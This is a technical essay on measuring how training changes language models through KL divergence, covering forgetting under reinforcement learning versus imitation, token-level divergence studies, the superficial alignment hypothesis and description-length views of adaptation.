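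They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the new task and the old ones. The old tasks included general knowledge, common-sense reasoning, following instructions and programming. For the robot, they included opening and closing drawers. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability. The gap was widest in maths, where imitation sharply lowered performance on the old tasks even when it improved maths only slightly. In supervised training on chemistry, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off as the model with 3 billion.

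The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π0‖π), the base-to-target divergence, measured only on prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure to noise in their estimates. In the digit experiment, measures of change in the network's weights explained 34% to 58% of the variation, and measures of change in its activations explained 52% to 55%.

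The digit task also let them construct the ideal demonstrations. For each image, they took the pretrained network's probabilities for the ten digits, removed the digits of the wrong parity and rescaled the rest. The result is the base model conditioned on being correct, which is the always-correct policy closest to the base model. Supervised training on labels drawn from this policy caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. In this experiment, the target policy mattered more than the training method. For a language model, the equivalent labels are the base model's own correct answers, and collecting one takes 1/p samples on average, where p is the base model's probability of answering correctly.

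### Does reinforcement learning find the closest policy?

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest policy that always succeeds, as measured by the target-to-base divergence, KL(π‖π0). Their measurements of forgetting, however, favour the base-to-target direction. The two directions can rank policies in opposite orders, so the theorem doesn't fully explain the measurements. Both directions pick the same ideal digit labels if one sets aside the infinite term that the base-to-target divergence contains for every labelling that is always right.

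A bigger problem is that the proof treats each update as a complete or nearly complete refit of the model to its own successful responses. Ordinary small steps can behave differently. Suppose a model has three responses, each with its own adjustable score. Two are correct, with probabilities of 2% and 1%, and the third is wrong. The closest policy that always succeeds keeps the two correct responses at a ratio of 2 to 1. But the gradient raises each correct response's score in proportion to its current probability, so the more likely one gains a larger share. By the time the model is right half the time, the ratio is 6 to 1, and at 90% it is about 16 to 1. This moves the model away from the closest policy, though the extra distance is only about 0.2 nats here. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the case that reinforcement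 learning stays close rests mainly on the experiments.

Other experiments find a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL(π0‖π) and the drop on other tasks across its models, methods and data sets, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. When it compared two kinds of supervised training, larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which traces the parts of a network responsible for a task, describes a model trained with reinforcement learning that kept more of its earlier skill than a supervised one, even though its outputs diverged more. Divergence on the new task therefore predicts forgetting fairly well but probably doesn't cause it.

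Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained an image-and-text model on seven tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy had fallen an average of 10.4 points from each task's best with supervised training, and 2.3 points with GRPO. Removing GRPO's KL penalty barely changed final accuracy on the seven tasks, although training became unstable and needed restarts. They attribute GRPO's smaller drop to selective updates. GRPO makes no update if all the sampled responses to a prompt earn the same reward, while imitation keeps pushing the model towards the demonstration even when the task is far beyond its ability.

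This is the factor p(1 − p) from the toy model, which approaches zero when success is very rare or nearly certain. On this account, reinforcement learning is slow to reach improbable targets for the same reason it does little damage elsewhere.

The two groups mostly fail to test each other's actual explanations. Shenfeld and colleagues assumed the other group credited reinforcement learning's use of wrong answers as negative examples. They showed that a version that learns only from its successes also forgets little, while a supervised method that uses wrong answers forgets about as much as imitation. But learning only from successes is still selective. The other group's test, removing the KL penalty, provides little evidence about implicit closeness, because Shenfeld and colleagues never used a penalty in their language-model comparison.

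Two results count somewhat against selective updates as the whole explanation. Supervised training on the ideal digit labels updates the model on every example, yet it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When Lai and colleagues removed the prompts on which the model never succeeded, which they regard as a source of noise, forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5. Their main comparison ran each method only once and used a learning rate ten times as high for supervised training, so some of the gap in forgetting may come from the settings.

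## Where in a response the divergence lies

A researcher cannot tell from a total such as the film-review model's 6.76 nats whether training changed every sentence a little or a few words a lot. To find out, the researcher can use the chain rule, having the tuned model write a response and calculating the divergence at each position.

### Which tokens chat tuning changes

This line of work began with *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). They had a chat model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token, and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. The patterns were similar across three pairs of base and tuned models, including two pairs in which the tuned model had only supervised fine-tuning.

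The tokens outside the base model's top three predictions were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length. People often cite these results in support of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

Ranks are a coarse measure, though, because a token counts as unchanged whenever both models rank it first, even if the base model gives it a probability of 40% and the tuned model 99%. That change adds about 0.86 nats to the KL divergence if the other tokens keep their relative proportions. Twenty such positions would add about 17 nats, more than the 11.5 needed to always answer in couplets.

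Lin and colleagues measured the KL divergence at each token position. The average at position k, d(k), covers only responses with at least k tokens, so adding up the averages would overstate the divergence over whole responses. That divergence is Σk s(k) × d(k), where s(k) is the share of responses with at least k tokens.

The per-token divergence fell over the response, as the mixture bound predicts for a character that the base model can recognize from the first few sentences. From about the fifth token onwards, the tuned model's chosen token had an average rank below five in the base model's predictions. The base model could also write a fluent answer by itself given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". But the total divergence can still be large, since small per-token differences add up over a long response.

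Other researchers found that safety tuning also acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a training method that keeps the divergence high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general prompts.

### Swapping tokens between two models

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in models trained to reason. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One training recipe, DAPO, has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability at each update. The other, SimpleRL, is more restrictive.

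The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two models from a fifty-fifty mixture of both. It can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so a single very surprising token can't dominate the results. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. These figures exclude each model's least probable tokens, but including them left the pattern much the same.

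Average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. A version of the model trained to imitate 42,000 example responses diverged at many more positions, throughout the response. This fits the earlier point that demonstrations introduce stylistic habits from outside the model.

To test whether the few changed positions mattered, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the models. In one direction, the base model wrote the response, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. In the other, the trained model wrote the response and the base model supplied the tokens at such positions. They ran both versions on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students. The counts below exclude swaps that left the token unchanged.

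| Training recipe | Tokens inserted | Number per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's, into base text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model's, into trained text | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's, into base text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's, into trained text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

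On the 2025 competition, inserting an average of 13 tokens from the SimpleRL model raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's own 12.7%. Inserting tokens at random positions helped very little. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token accounted for the gain. Most of the base-model tokens that ruined the trained models' solutions looked reasonable in context.

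The chain rule also limits how far such a mixed policy can be from the trained model. Suppose the trained model supplies the token whenever the KL divergence at a position exceeds ε. Those tokens add nothing to the distance, and every other token adds at most ε. If a response has N other tokens on average, then

KL(mixed policy ‖ trained model) ≤ ε × N.

With ε = 0.03 and N = 1,000, the upper limit on the distance is 30 nats, which is large. Meng and colleagues expect the true distance to be far smaller because the two models nearly agree at most positions.

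### How much of the gain each change recovers

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several explanations of such gains on the same model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then tried to reproduce the improvement by changing only how the base model generated text. In the table, a "disagreement" is a position where the two models' most probable tokens differ.

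| How the response is generated | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Sharpened sampling at uncertain positions | 9.8% | none |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model, with the trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | none |
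| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

Sharpened sampling tests whether the base model's likeliest responses are already the good ones. It raises the probability of every complete response to the fourth power and rescales, so likely responses become much likelier. On MATH-500, which is easier than AIME, sharpening raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model. On AIME it brought no consistent gain. It scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but always taking the most probable token did about as well, at 13.3%.

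This is evidence against using a response's likelihood to judge its quality on hard problems. However, the sampler may have caused part of the failure. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more of them ended in repetition.

Using the trained model's token wherever it differed from the base model's changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

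All the mixed AIME responses began with "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues tried forcing that word alone, which recovered 35% of the gain. That figure is rough, because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6% accuracy, and the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 percentage points, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.6, so the opening probably accounts for the smaller part of the gain.

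The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. The base model did much worse when a rule inserted "Wait" after a formula every time the model was about to start a new section, whether or not there was anything to check. The trained model placed the word more usefully in a successful mixed response to a problem that asked how many pairs of integers satisfy an equation. The response had counted 51 pairs of one kind and 67 of another, for a total of 118, and the trained model supplied "Wait" where the base model would have started a new section. The base model then wrote most of the check, found that one pair had been counted in both groups, and gave the correct answer, 117.

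### Nats and outcomes

A changed token has its effect largely through the text that follows it. Both models condition on that token from then on, and the base model may continue quite differently because of it. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens in the mixed AIME responses, yet these responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

A change of a few nats can therefore have a large effect on accuracy. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made Olmo-3-7B start every answer with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". This two-token opening raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, while a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. The base model gave the opening a probability of 0.14. If that figure held for every problem, a policy that always used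 the opening and then continued as the base model would be 2.0 nats from the base model, compared with 3.0 nats for the policy that always ends with a question.

In the same study, the KL divergence between a base model and its trained version peaked at the first two positions. The opening seems to work because of what followed it in the training data, where "Okay" began 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the later part of pretraining, accuracy with "Chicken" in the opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. They found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, so two nats of divergence won't have this large an effect on every model.

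But a small number of changed tokens can add up to a large divergence. The mixed responses on AIME contained about 250 borrowed tokens each. At each disagreement, the mixed policy always uses the borrowed token, but the base model gives it a probability of at most 50% because another token ranks higher. Each borrowed token therefore adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence. This puts the mixed policy at least 173 nats from the base model, while the policy that always writes the random string is 108 nats away.

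Correct answers are much closer to the base model than 173 nats. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems at least once and the trained model 61.4%. The mixed policy solved 67.5%, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Choosing one model or the other for each whole response, in proportions that gave the same single-attempt accuracy, solved 61.5%. Most of that divergence must come from the particular way the mixed policy reaches its answers.

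Many of those nats come from wording. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct mixed responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the 9,099 changes to the text were ordinary word changes. Across all the mixed responses, the trained model replaced "Perhaps" with "Maybe" 1,309 times. KL divergence counts such a change in the same way as one that improves accuracy. If the base model gives "Maybe" a probability of 20%, always writing it adds 1.6 nats, not much less than the opening that nearly doubled Olmo's accuracy.

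Removing the stylistic tokens from the sum wouldn't fix this, because style can affect whether an answer is correct. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which starting with "To find" led a model to give a more orderly answer. The paper classifies this change as superficial, but also finds that such restructuring helps models give correct answers more consistently.

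The direction of a change in a token's probability is more informative than its size. The Qwen Pilot Team (*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, 2026) let base models draw each token and replaced those whose probability reinforcement learning had lowered the most. Replacing about 10% of tokens was enough to match the trained models on AIME 2024. Choosing positions by KL divergence required clearly more replacements. This makes sense because the divergence at a position is the same whether the base model drew a good token there or a bad one.

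### Why sparse changes need not be superficial

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning selects among options the base model already has and adds no new capability. Across four pairs of base and trained models, training changed the top-ranked token at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the new token was nearly always among the base model's top five. Inserting the trained model's token at those positions in the base model's output reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, while inserting random tokens from the base model's top 20 didn't help.

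The exact match is weak evidence because it follows from the setup. Both models always took their most probable token, so correcting every difference reproduces the trained model's response. The failure of random tokens is more informative, since it shows that even when a good token is among the base model's candidates, something still has to select it.

The base model's own first choice doesn't do this well enough. In the AIME experiment, using it at the disagreements gave 14.7% accuracy, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's choice at positions picked by the same rule. Finding the positions is easier than knowing which token to put there. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier that used mainly the base model's confidence and ranked a high-divergence position above an ordinary one at least 97% of the time. On this evidence, much of what the model gained from training was knowing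 which token to choose.

A few tokens from a larger model can even give a small model ability it lacks. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model supplied about 13% of the tokens in responses by a 0.6-billion-parameter base model. Average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 13.0% to 52.4%, compared with 43.4% for the small model's own reasoning version. Supplying only the 4% of tokens where the models disagreed most gave 29.1%, more than supplying 25% at random (26.4%) or the first 25% (25.7%).

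These two models also disagreed mostly on a small share of tokens, even though one is more than ten times the size of the other and far better at maths. Much of any solution is copying numbers, finishing words and following grammar, which both models can do. One would therefore expect sparse divergence whether or not the stronger model can do something new.

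## The superficial alignment hypothesis and the information needed to adapt a model

Researchers often take the token comparisons as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, they reasoned, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

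The word "subdistribution" suggests the conditioned base model from earlier. Let A be the set of responses in an assistant's format. On this reading, the hypothesis is that a good assistant is close to π0(· | x, A), whose KL divergence from the base model is −ln P0(A | x) nats. Everything else about the assistant, including how often it is right, would match what the base model does when it answers in that format. Zhou and colleagues didn't put it this way, but this version is testable because it implies that more training shouldn't help once the format is right.

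### One thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA by imitation alone on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with chat models available in April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

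Adding more examples of the same kind did little. A 16-fold increase in Stack Exchange data did not improve the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model's replies, as graded by ChatGPT. But adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training set raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45% to 76%.

As training went on, LIMA gave lower probability to held-out Stack Exchange answers, while the graded quality of its own answers improved. The probability of particular reference answers was again a poor guide to behaviour, so Zhou and colleagues chose the final model by hand.

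### Three claims under one name

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, sort the evidence for the hypothesis into three kinds. Some of it shows that a model needs few examples to adapt, some that it needs changes to few parameters, and some that it needs only a prompt or another change in how it generates text. As statements about distributions, these are different claims:

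| Claim | What it says about the target policy π |
|---|---|
| Few examples suffice | The base model already gives π enough weight for a few examples to single it out |
| Few parameters need to change | Changing a few numbers in the network can produce a policy πk with a small KL(π‖πk) |
| No weights need to change | Some prompt c makes KL(π‖π0(· \| c, x)) small |

Only the claim about examples depends directly on how likely the target already is. If fine-tuning worked like Bayesian updating on the mixture described earlier, a few examples would identify a rare target, just as a few sentences identified a rare character.

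The claim about parameters doesn't follow from either of the others. For example, a model can learn to recite a fixed document of 10,000 random tokens by fine-tuning on just one example, repeated many times, and it can recite the document without training if the prompt contains it. But the document contains about 156,000 bits, so storing it in the network takes nearly 10,000 parameters at 16 bits each.

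Changing one parameter can also make a model write random tokens, which a prompt probably can't do. If a single number scales all of the network's token scores, setting it to zero makes every token equally likely, and the model's divergence from the base model grows with every token. The existence of a good prompt doesn't imply that a few examples are enough, because finding the prompt may require testing many candidates on thousands of problems. A few examples may also work in training but fail in a prompt.

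Adapting a model by training only a few parameters can still take many examples. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which set how far the weights moved in fixed, random directions. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. But it used all 7,500 training problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, or 90,000 attempts in total, and the model had already been instruction-tuned.

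With the same 13 numbers, imitation reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained by imitation has to store everything in a demonstration, relevant or not. In reinforcement learning, all the useful information is in the reward, which carries at most one bit per attempt. Their result is less striking in a second comparison, which takes its baseline from earlier work. There the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training the 13 numbers adds 3.6 points on that test and 10 on a harder maths test.

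### The case against the hypothesis

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples in maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. In maths and multi-step questions, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. Tuning therefore did more than select a format, because otherwise accuracy would have stopped rising once the format was right.

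In their test of LIMA's data, Llama-3-8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 GSM8K examples. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the more accurate GSM8K-trained model 0.24% of the time. This seriously weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis, which was mostly preference judgments. On the multi-step questions, however, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model, by 57% to 20%.

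Fine-tuning can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. The base model correctly answered 8 of 100 direct questions about them before fine-tuning on the events and 65 after. A copy first trained on multi-step questions reached 81. It also answered 55 follow-up questions that required using the new fact, compared with 37 for the base model. That copy had answered 32 of the direct questions before it saw the events, so some of the facts were apparently not new or were easy to guess. Even so, a small number of examples taught the model answers it had almost never given before, rather than bringing out knowledge it already had.

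Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong, mainly because it generalizes from chat. He argues that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and improve its scores on chat evaluations, but that the gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on maths problems can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning and raise its scores on many reasoning tests. This training also takes a growing share of computing power. For DeepSeek R1, an early open reasoning model, it took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and Lambert reports that the scale has increased greatly since then.

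Lambert accepts the general idea that post-training draws out a base model's potential. He compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, with the team improving the rest of the car around it over the season. In one example, a new round of post-training raised a small model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48 with most of its pretraining unchanged. But he thinks this view is likely to hold only for lighter post-training, not for the most compute-intensive models.

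*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* tries to measure how much of alignment is superficial, which it defines as what a model can gain from retraining only its output layer. This layer turns the network's final internal state into token scores. The researchers froze the rest of Llama-2 and trained the layer to minimize the KL divergence from the chat version's next-token probabilities. The resulting model avoided toxic and unsafe answers as completely as the fully aligned one. It recovered 78% of the chat model's gain on a test of truthfulness but only 58% of its gain on the math benchmark GSM8K.

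The remaining divergence was near zero for about the first ten tokens of a response and larger after that. In one example, the partly retrained model set out a bakery bill correctly but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat model got the correct total of 694. The mistake is in arithmetic, not format, so it fits the critics' view that reasoning needs more than a change of style.

### Adaptation as a short program

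Part of this dispute comes from undefined words such as "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with a length in bits. They define a task T by its inputs, how often each input occurs, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at score δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with access to the model:

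C(Tδ | θ) = min { len(P) : score of P using θ ≥ δ }.

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems without a pretrained model would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle language as well as arithmetic. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis as the claim that many such tasks become simple once a program can use a pretrained model. They plot the whole trade-off between program length and score, rather than choosing a length that counts as short or a score that counts as high.

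Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, for the same reason that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. But the length of any working program is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote programs in Python and measured the total length of each script and the data it needed, excluding Python's libraries.

The adapter programs store the trained numbers directly, at 16 bits each or at a lower precision chosen during training. The prompt programs store a compressed prompt of examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress the prompt with arithmetic coding, which shrinks a text to about its negative log-probability in bits.

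The fine-tuning programs contain compressed examples and a script that trains on them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical models and the same questions, but only Alice has the answers. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's probabilities and sends it to Bob, who decodes it. Both then train on that example in exactly the same way and use the updated model for the next answer. After the last answer, Bob has the trained model, although Alice never sent him any weights. The message contains −log2 p bits for each answer, where p is the answer's probability under the model at that point.

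An answer's length in this code depends on both its behaviour and its wording, and a program that stores demonstrations has to include both. As with the earlier paraphrases, wording can account for most of a free-form reply's code length.

### How few bits it can take

On GSM8K, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Most of those bits encode the script, which takes 2,832 bits for fine-tuning on examples and 3,704 for prompting, so at most about 1,500 bits (190 bytes) can be information about the task. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

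Prompts gave the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a subset of examples gave those of medium length, and adapters gave the longest. Higher scores took far more information. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a photograph. That program was around 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%.

Pretrained models often needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores. Olmo3-7B needed 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys mechanical rules such as using no commas. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, levelled off on GSM8K only at 5 × 10^10 bits, about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, program length hardly mattered beyond 10,000 bits, and the best scores were higher. For example, SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%.

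The gigabyte figure is probably a very loose upper limit. It is about the size of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the program seems to contain the whole fine-tuned network. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the compressed GSM8K training set at 3 × 10^7 bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should be over a thousand times shorter.

Post-training on benchmark examples may also explain part of the drop in complexity. Both models' post-training data included training examples for GSM8K and IFEval, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. To separate out this effect, they also ran the comparison on translation and a test of logical inference. But low complexity after post-training doesn't show that pretraining had already supplied the ability, because the information added in post-training doesn't count towards the length of a program that starts from the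 post-trained model. Olmo3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens.

### Do the replies work?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond to Lambert and to Raghavendra and colleagues by making the score part of the definition. A task can need little information to reach 72% accuracy and much more to reach 90%, so accuracy that keeps rising with more data doesn't contradict their version of the hypothesis. They also repeated the output-layer experiment on Olmo3-7B and got neither short programs nor high accuracy. They see no reason why superficial changes should be confined to one layer.

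The reply about the output layer is convincing. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, that layer has about 131 million weights, so retraining it is hardly a small change by their measure. The reply about rising accuracy succeeds partly by weakening the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues claimed that tuning teaches a format. The new version allows the few bits to contain anything, including a hint about how to reason, and any task with a steep early improvement supports it. This version would be hard to refute unless it specified a length and score.

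Evidence is also missing that these tasks are complex without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they can't estimate how long the shortest program would be in that case. In their tests, a randomly initialized Olmo3-7B never got above 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% after pretraining, but this only shows that their methods fail without pretraining. The random network did reach 26.6% on IFEval, so part of that test must be simple for almost any program. They also tried combining examples with adapters but couldn't get shorter programs. Their limits on program length may be close to the true values, or they may have combined the two methods poorly.

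Lambert's point about computing power is still partly right, because program length doesn't count the work of finding the program. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained take up only 208 bits, but finding them took 90,000 attempts at maths problems. A large training run can thus produce an adaptation that is short to write down. In that case the hypothesis would be right about how much information the adaptation needs, but misleading as a guide to how much training to do.

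### Rules that are short but improbable

The total −ln P0(A) grows with the number of prompts, but program length does not, because a program needs to contain the rule only once. The closest policy that always answers in couplets has a KL divergence of 11.5 nats, or 16.6 bits, from the base model on each prompt. The base model answers each prompt separately, so the divergences add up to 16,600 bits for 1,000 prompts and 16.6 million bits for a million.

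| Target | Divergence per prompt | Summed over 1,000 prompts | Information in the program, without the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always end with a question | 4.3 bits | 4,300 bits | One instruction |
| Always answer in couplets | 16.6 bits | 16,600 bits | One instruction |
| Always give the same random string | 156 bits | 156,000 bits | 156 bits |
| Give the yes or no that a coin toss assigned to each prompt | 1 bit | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

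The first two rows assume that the base model would follow the instruction. In the last row, the base model is equally likely to write yes or no. The coin-toss target is the closest of the four to the base model per prompt, but its program needs the most information because the answer to one prompt doesn't help predict the next. Averaging the divergence over prompts instead of summing it would keep it from growing with the number of prompts, but would still rank the random string as the least natural target and the coin tosses as the most natural.

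Learning connects the two measures. Suppose a model trains on couplet replies one at a time, and each one halves the negative log-probability of replying in couplets. The first reply contributes 11.5 nats, the second 5.75, and so on, so the total never exceeds 23 nats. Without learning, every reply would contribute 11.5 nats.

Donoway and colleagues turn this into a measurable quantity, the excess description length. Let ℓi be the negative log-probability of answer i just before the model trains on it, and L the average for new answers after training. For n answers, the excess is

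Σi ℓi − n × L.

The subtraction removes what remains unpredictable after training, such as free choices of wording. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) makes a similar split and treats the excess as the description length of the final model. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) uses code length to compare fine-tuning with putting the same examples in the model's context.

For the coin tosses, the excess is zero on new prompts, since a model can memorize the answers without learning anything that generalizes. When a task involves both a format and a skill, Donoway and colleagues expect the model to learn the format in an early burst and the skill more slowly, much like the pattern of errors that Raghavendra and colleagues found. They recommend scoring only the answer tokens so that the format doesn't hide the skill. Their examples are simplified models, and the excess depends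 on the training algorithm as well as the base model and target.

A low likelihood can also make an example more informative. If a learner considers 1,000 rules equally likely and sees an answer that only one of them predicts, that answer identifies the rule. The learner had given the answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, so encoding it takes 6.9 nats. A model can therefore learn a target from only one or two examples even if the target is improbable on every prompt, provided the right rule is already among the model's candidates.

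Program length doesn't account for running time, where likelihood matters most. A short program could answer in couplets by sampling replies from the base model until one passes a rhyme checker. This would work without training the model or relying on it to follow instructions, but it would take 100,000 samples per prompt on average. On-policy reinforcement learning would need as many samples on average to get its first success, even when the rule it has to learn fits in one sentence.

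## Prompting as a baseline

If some text placed before a question makes the base model show a behaviour, the behaviour was available without training. To find out what fine-tuning added, a developer should therefore compare the fine-tuned model with the base model under a good prompt. Write x for the question and c for the added text, which may be an instruction, some examples or both. The prompted probability is

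P0(A | c, x) = Σ π0(y | c, x), summed over all y in A.

This is the behaviour probability defined earlier, but with c added to the prompt. The developer chooses c, and the baseline is the highest probability that any reasonable c achieves.

Some prompts would make the test meaningless. A prompt that contains the random string of ten tokens and asks for a copy may well make the string likely, but only because the developer supplied all 108 nats of it. If the prompt c can differ from question to question, it can contain the answers. A prompt is also a short program in the sense of the previous section, so the comparison should include its length.

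### How a prompt shifts the odds

Suppose again that the base model is a mixture, which writes as the target π with weight w and as some other policy ρ otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the target's weight after the model has read c is

w(c) = w × π(c) / [ w × π(c) + (1 − w) × ρ(c) ],

where π(c) and ρ(c) are the probabilities that the two policies give to the text c. In log-odds, the prompt simply adds its evidence to the prior:

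ln [ w(c) / (1 − w(c)) ] = ln [ w / (1 − w) ] + ln [ π(c) / ρ(c) ].

The question x is also evidence, but here we can leave its effect in w. On this account, a prompt only raises the weight of a way of writing that the model already contains.

Suppose the target is a way of writing with a prior weight of 1 in 10,000, or −9.2 in log-odds. Suppose also that each demonstration in the prompt is about 7.4 times as probable under the target as under everything else, which adds 2 nats to the log-odds.

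| Demonstrations | Log-odds | Weight of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.2 | 0.01% |
| 2 | −5.2 | 0.5% |
| 4 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 7 | 4.8 | 99% |

About five demonstrations bring the target to even odds. If its prior weight were ten times smaller, the prompt would need another 2.3 nats of evidence, or slightly more than one extra demonstration. When the demonstrations are drawn from the target itself, each provides evidence equal, on average, to the KL divergence of the target from the rest of the mixture, so a distinctive style needs fewer examples than a subtle one.

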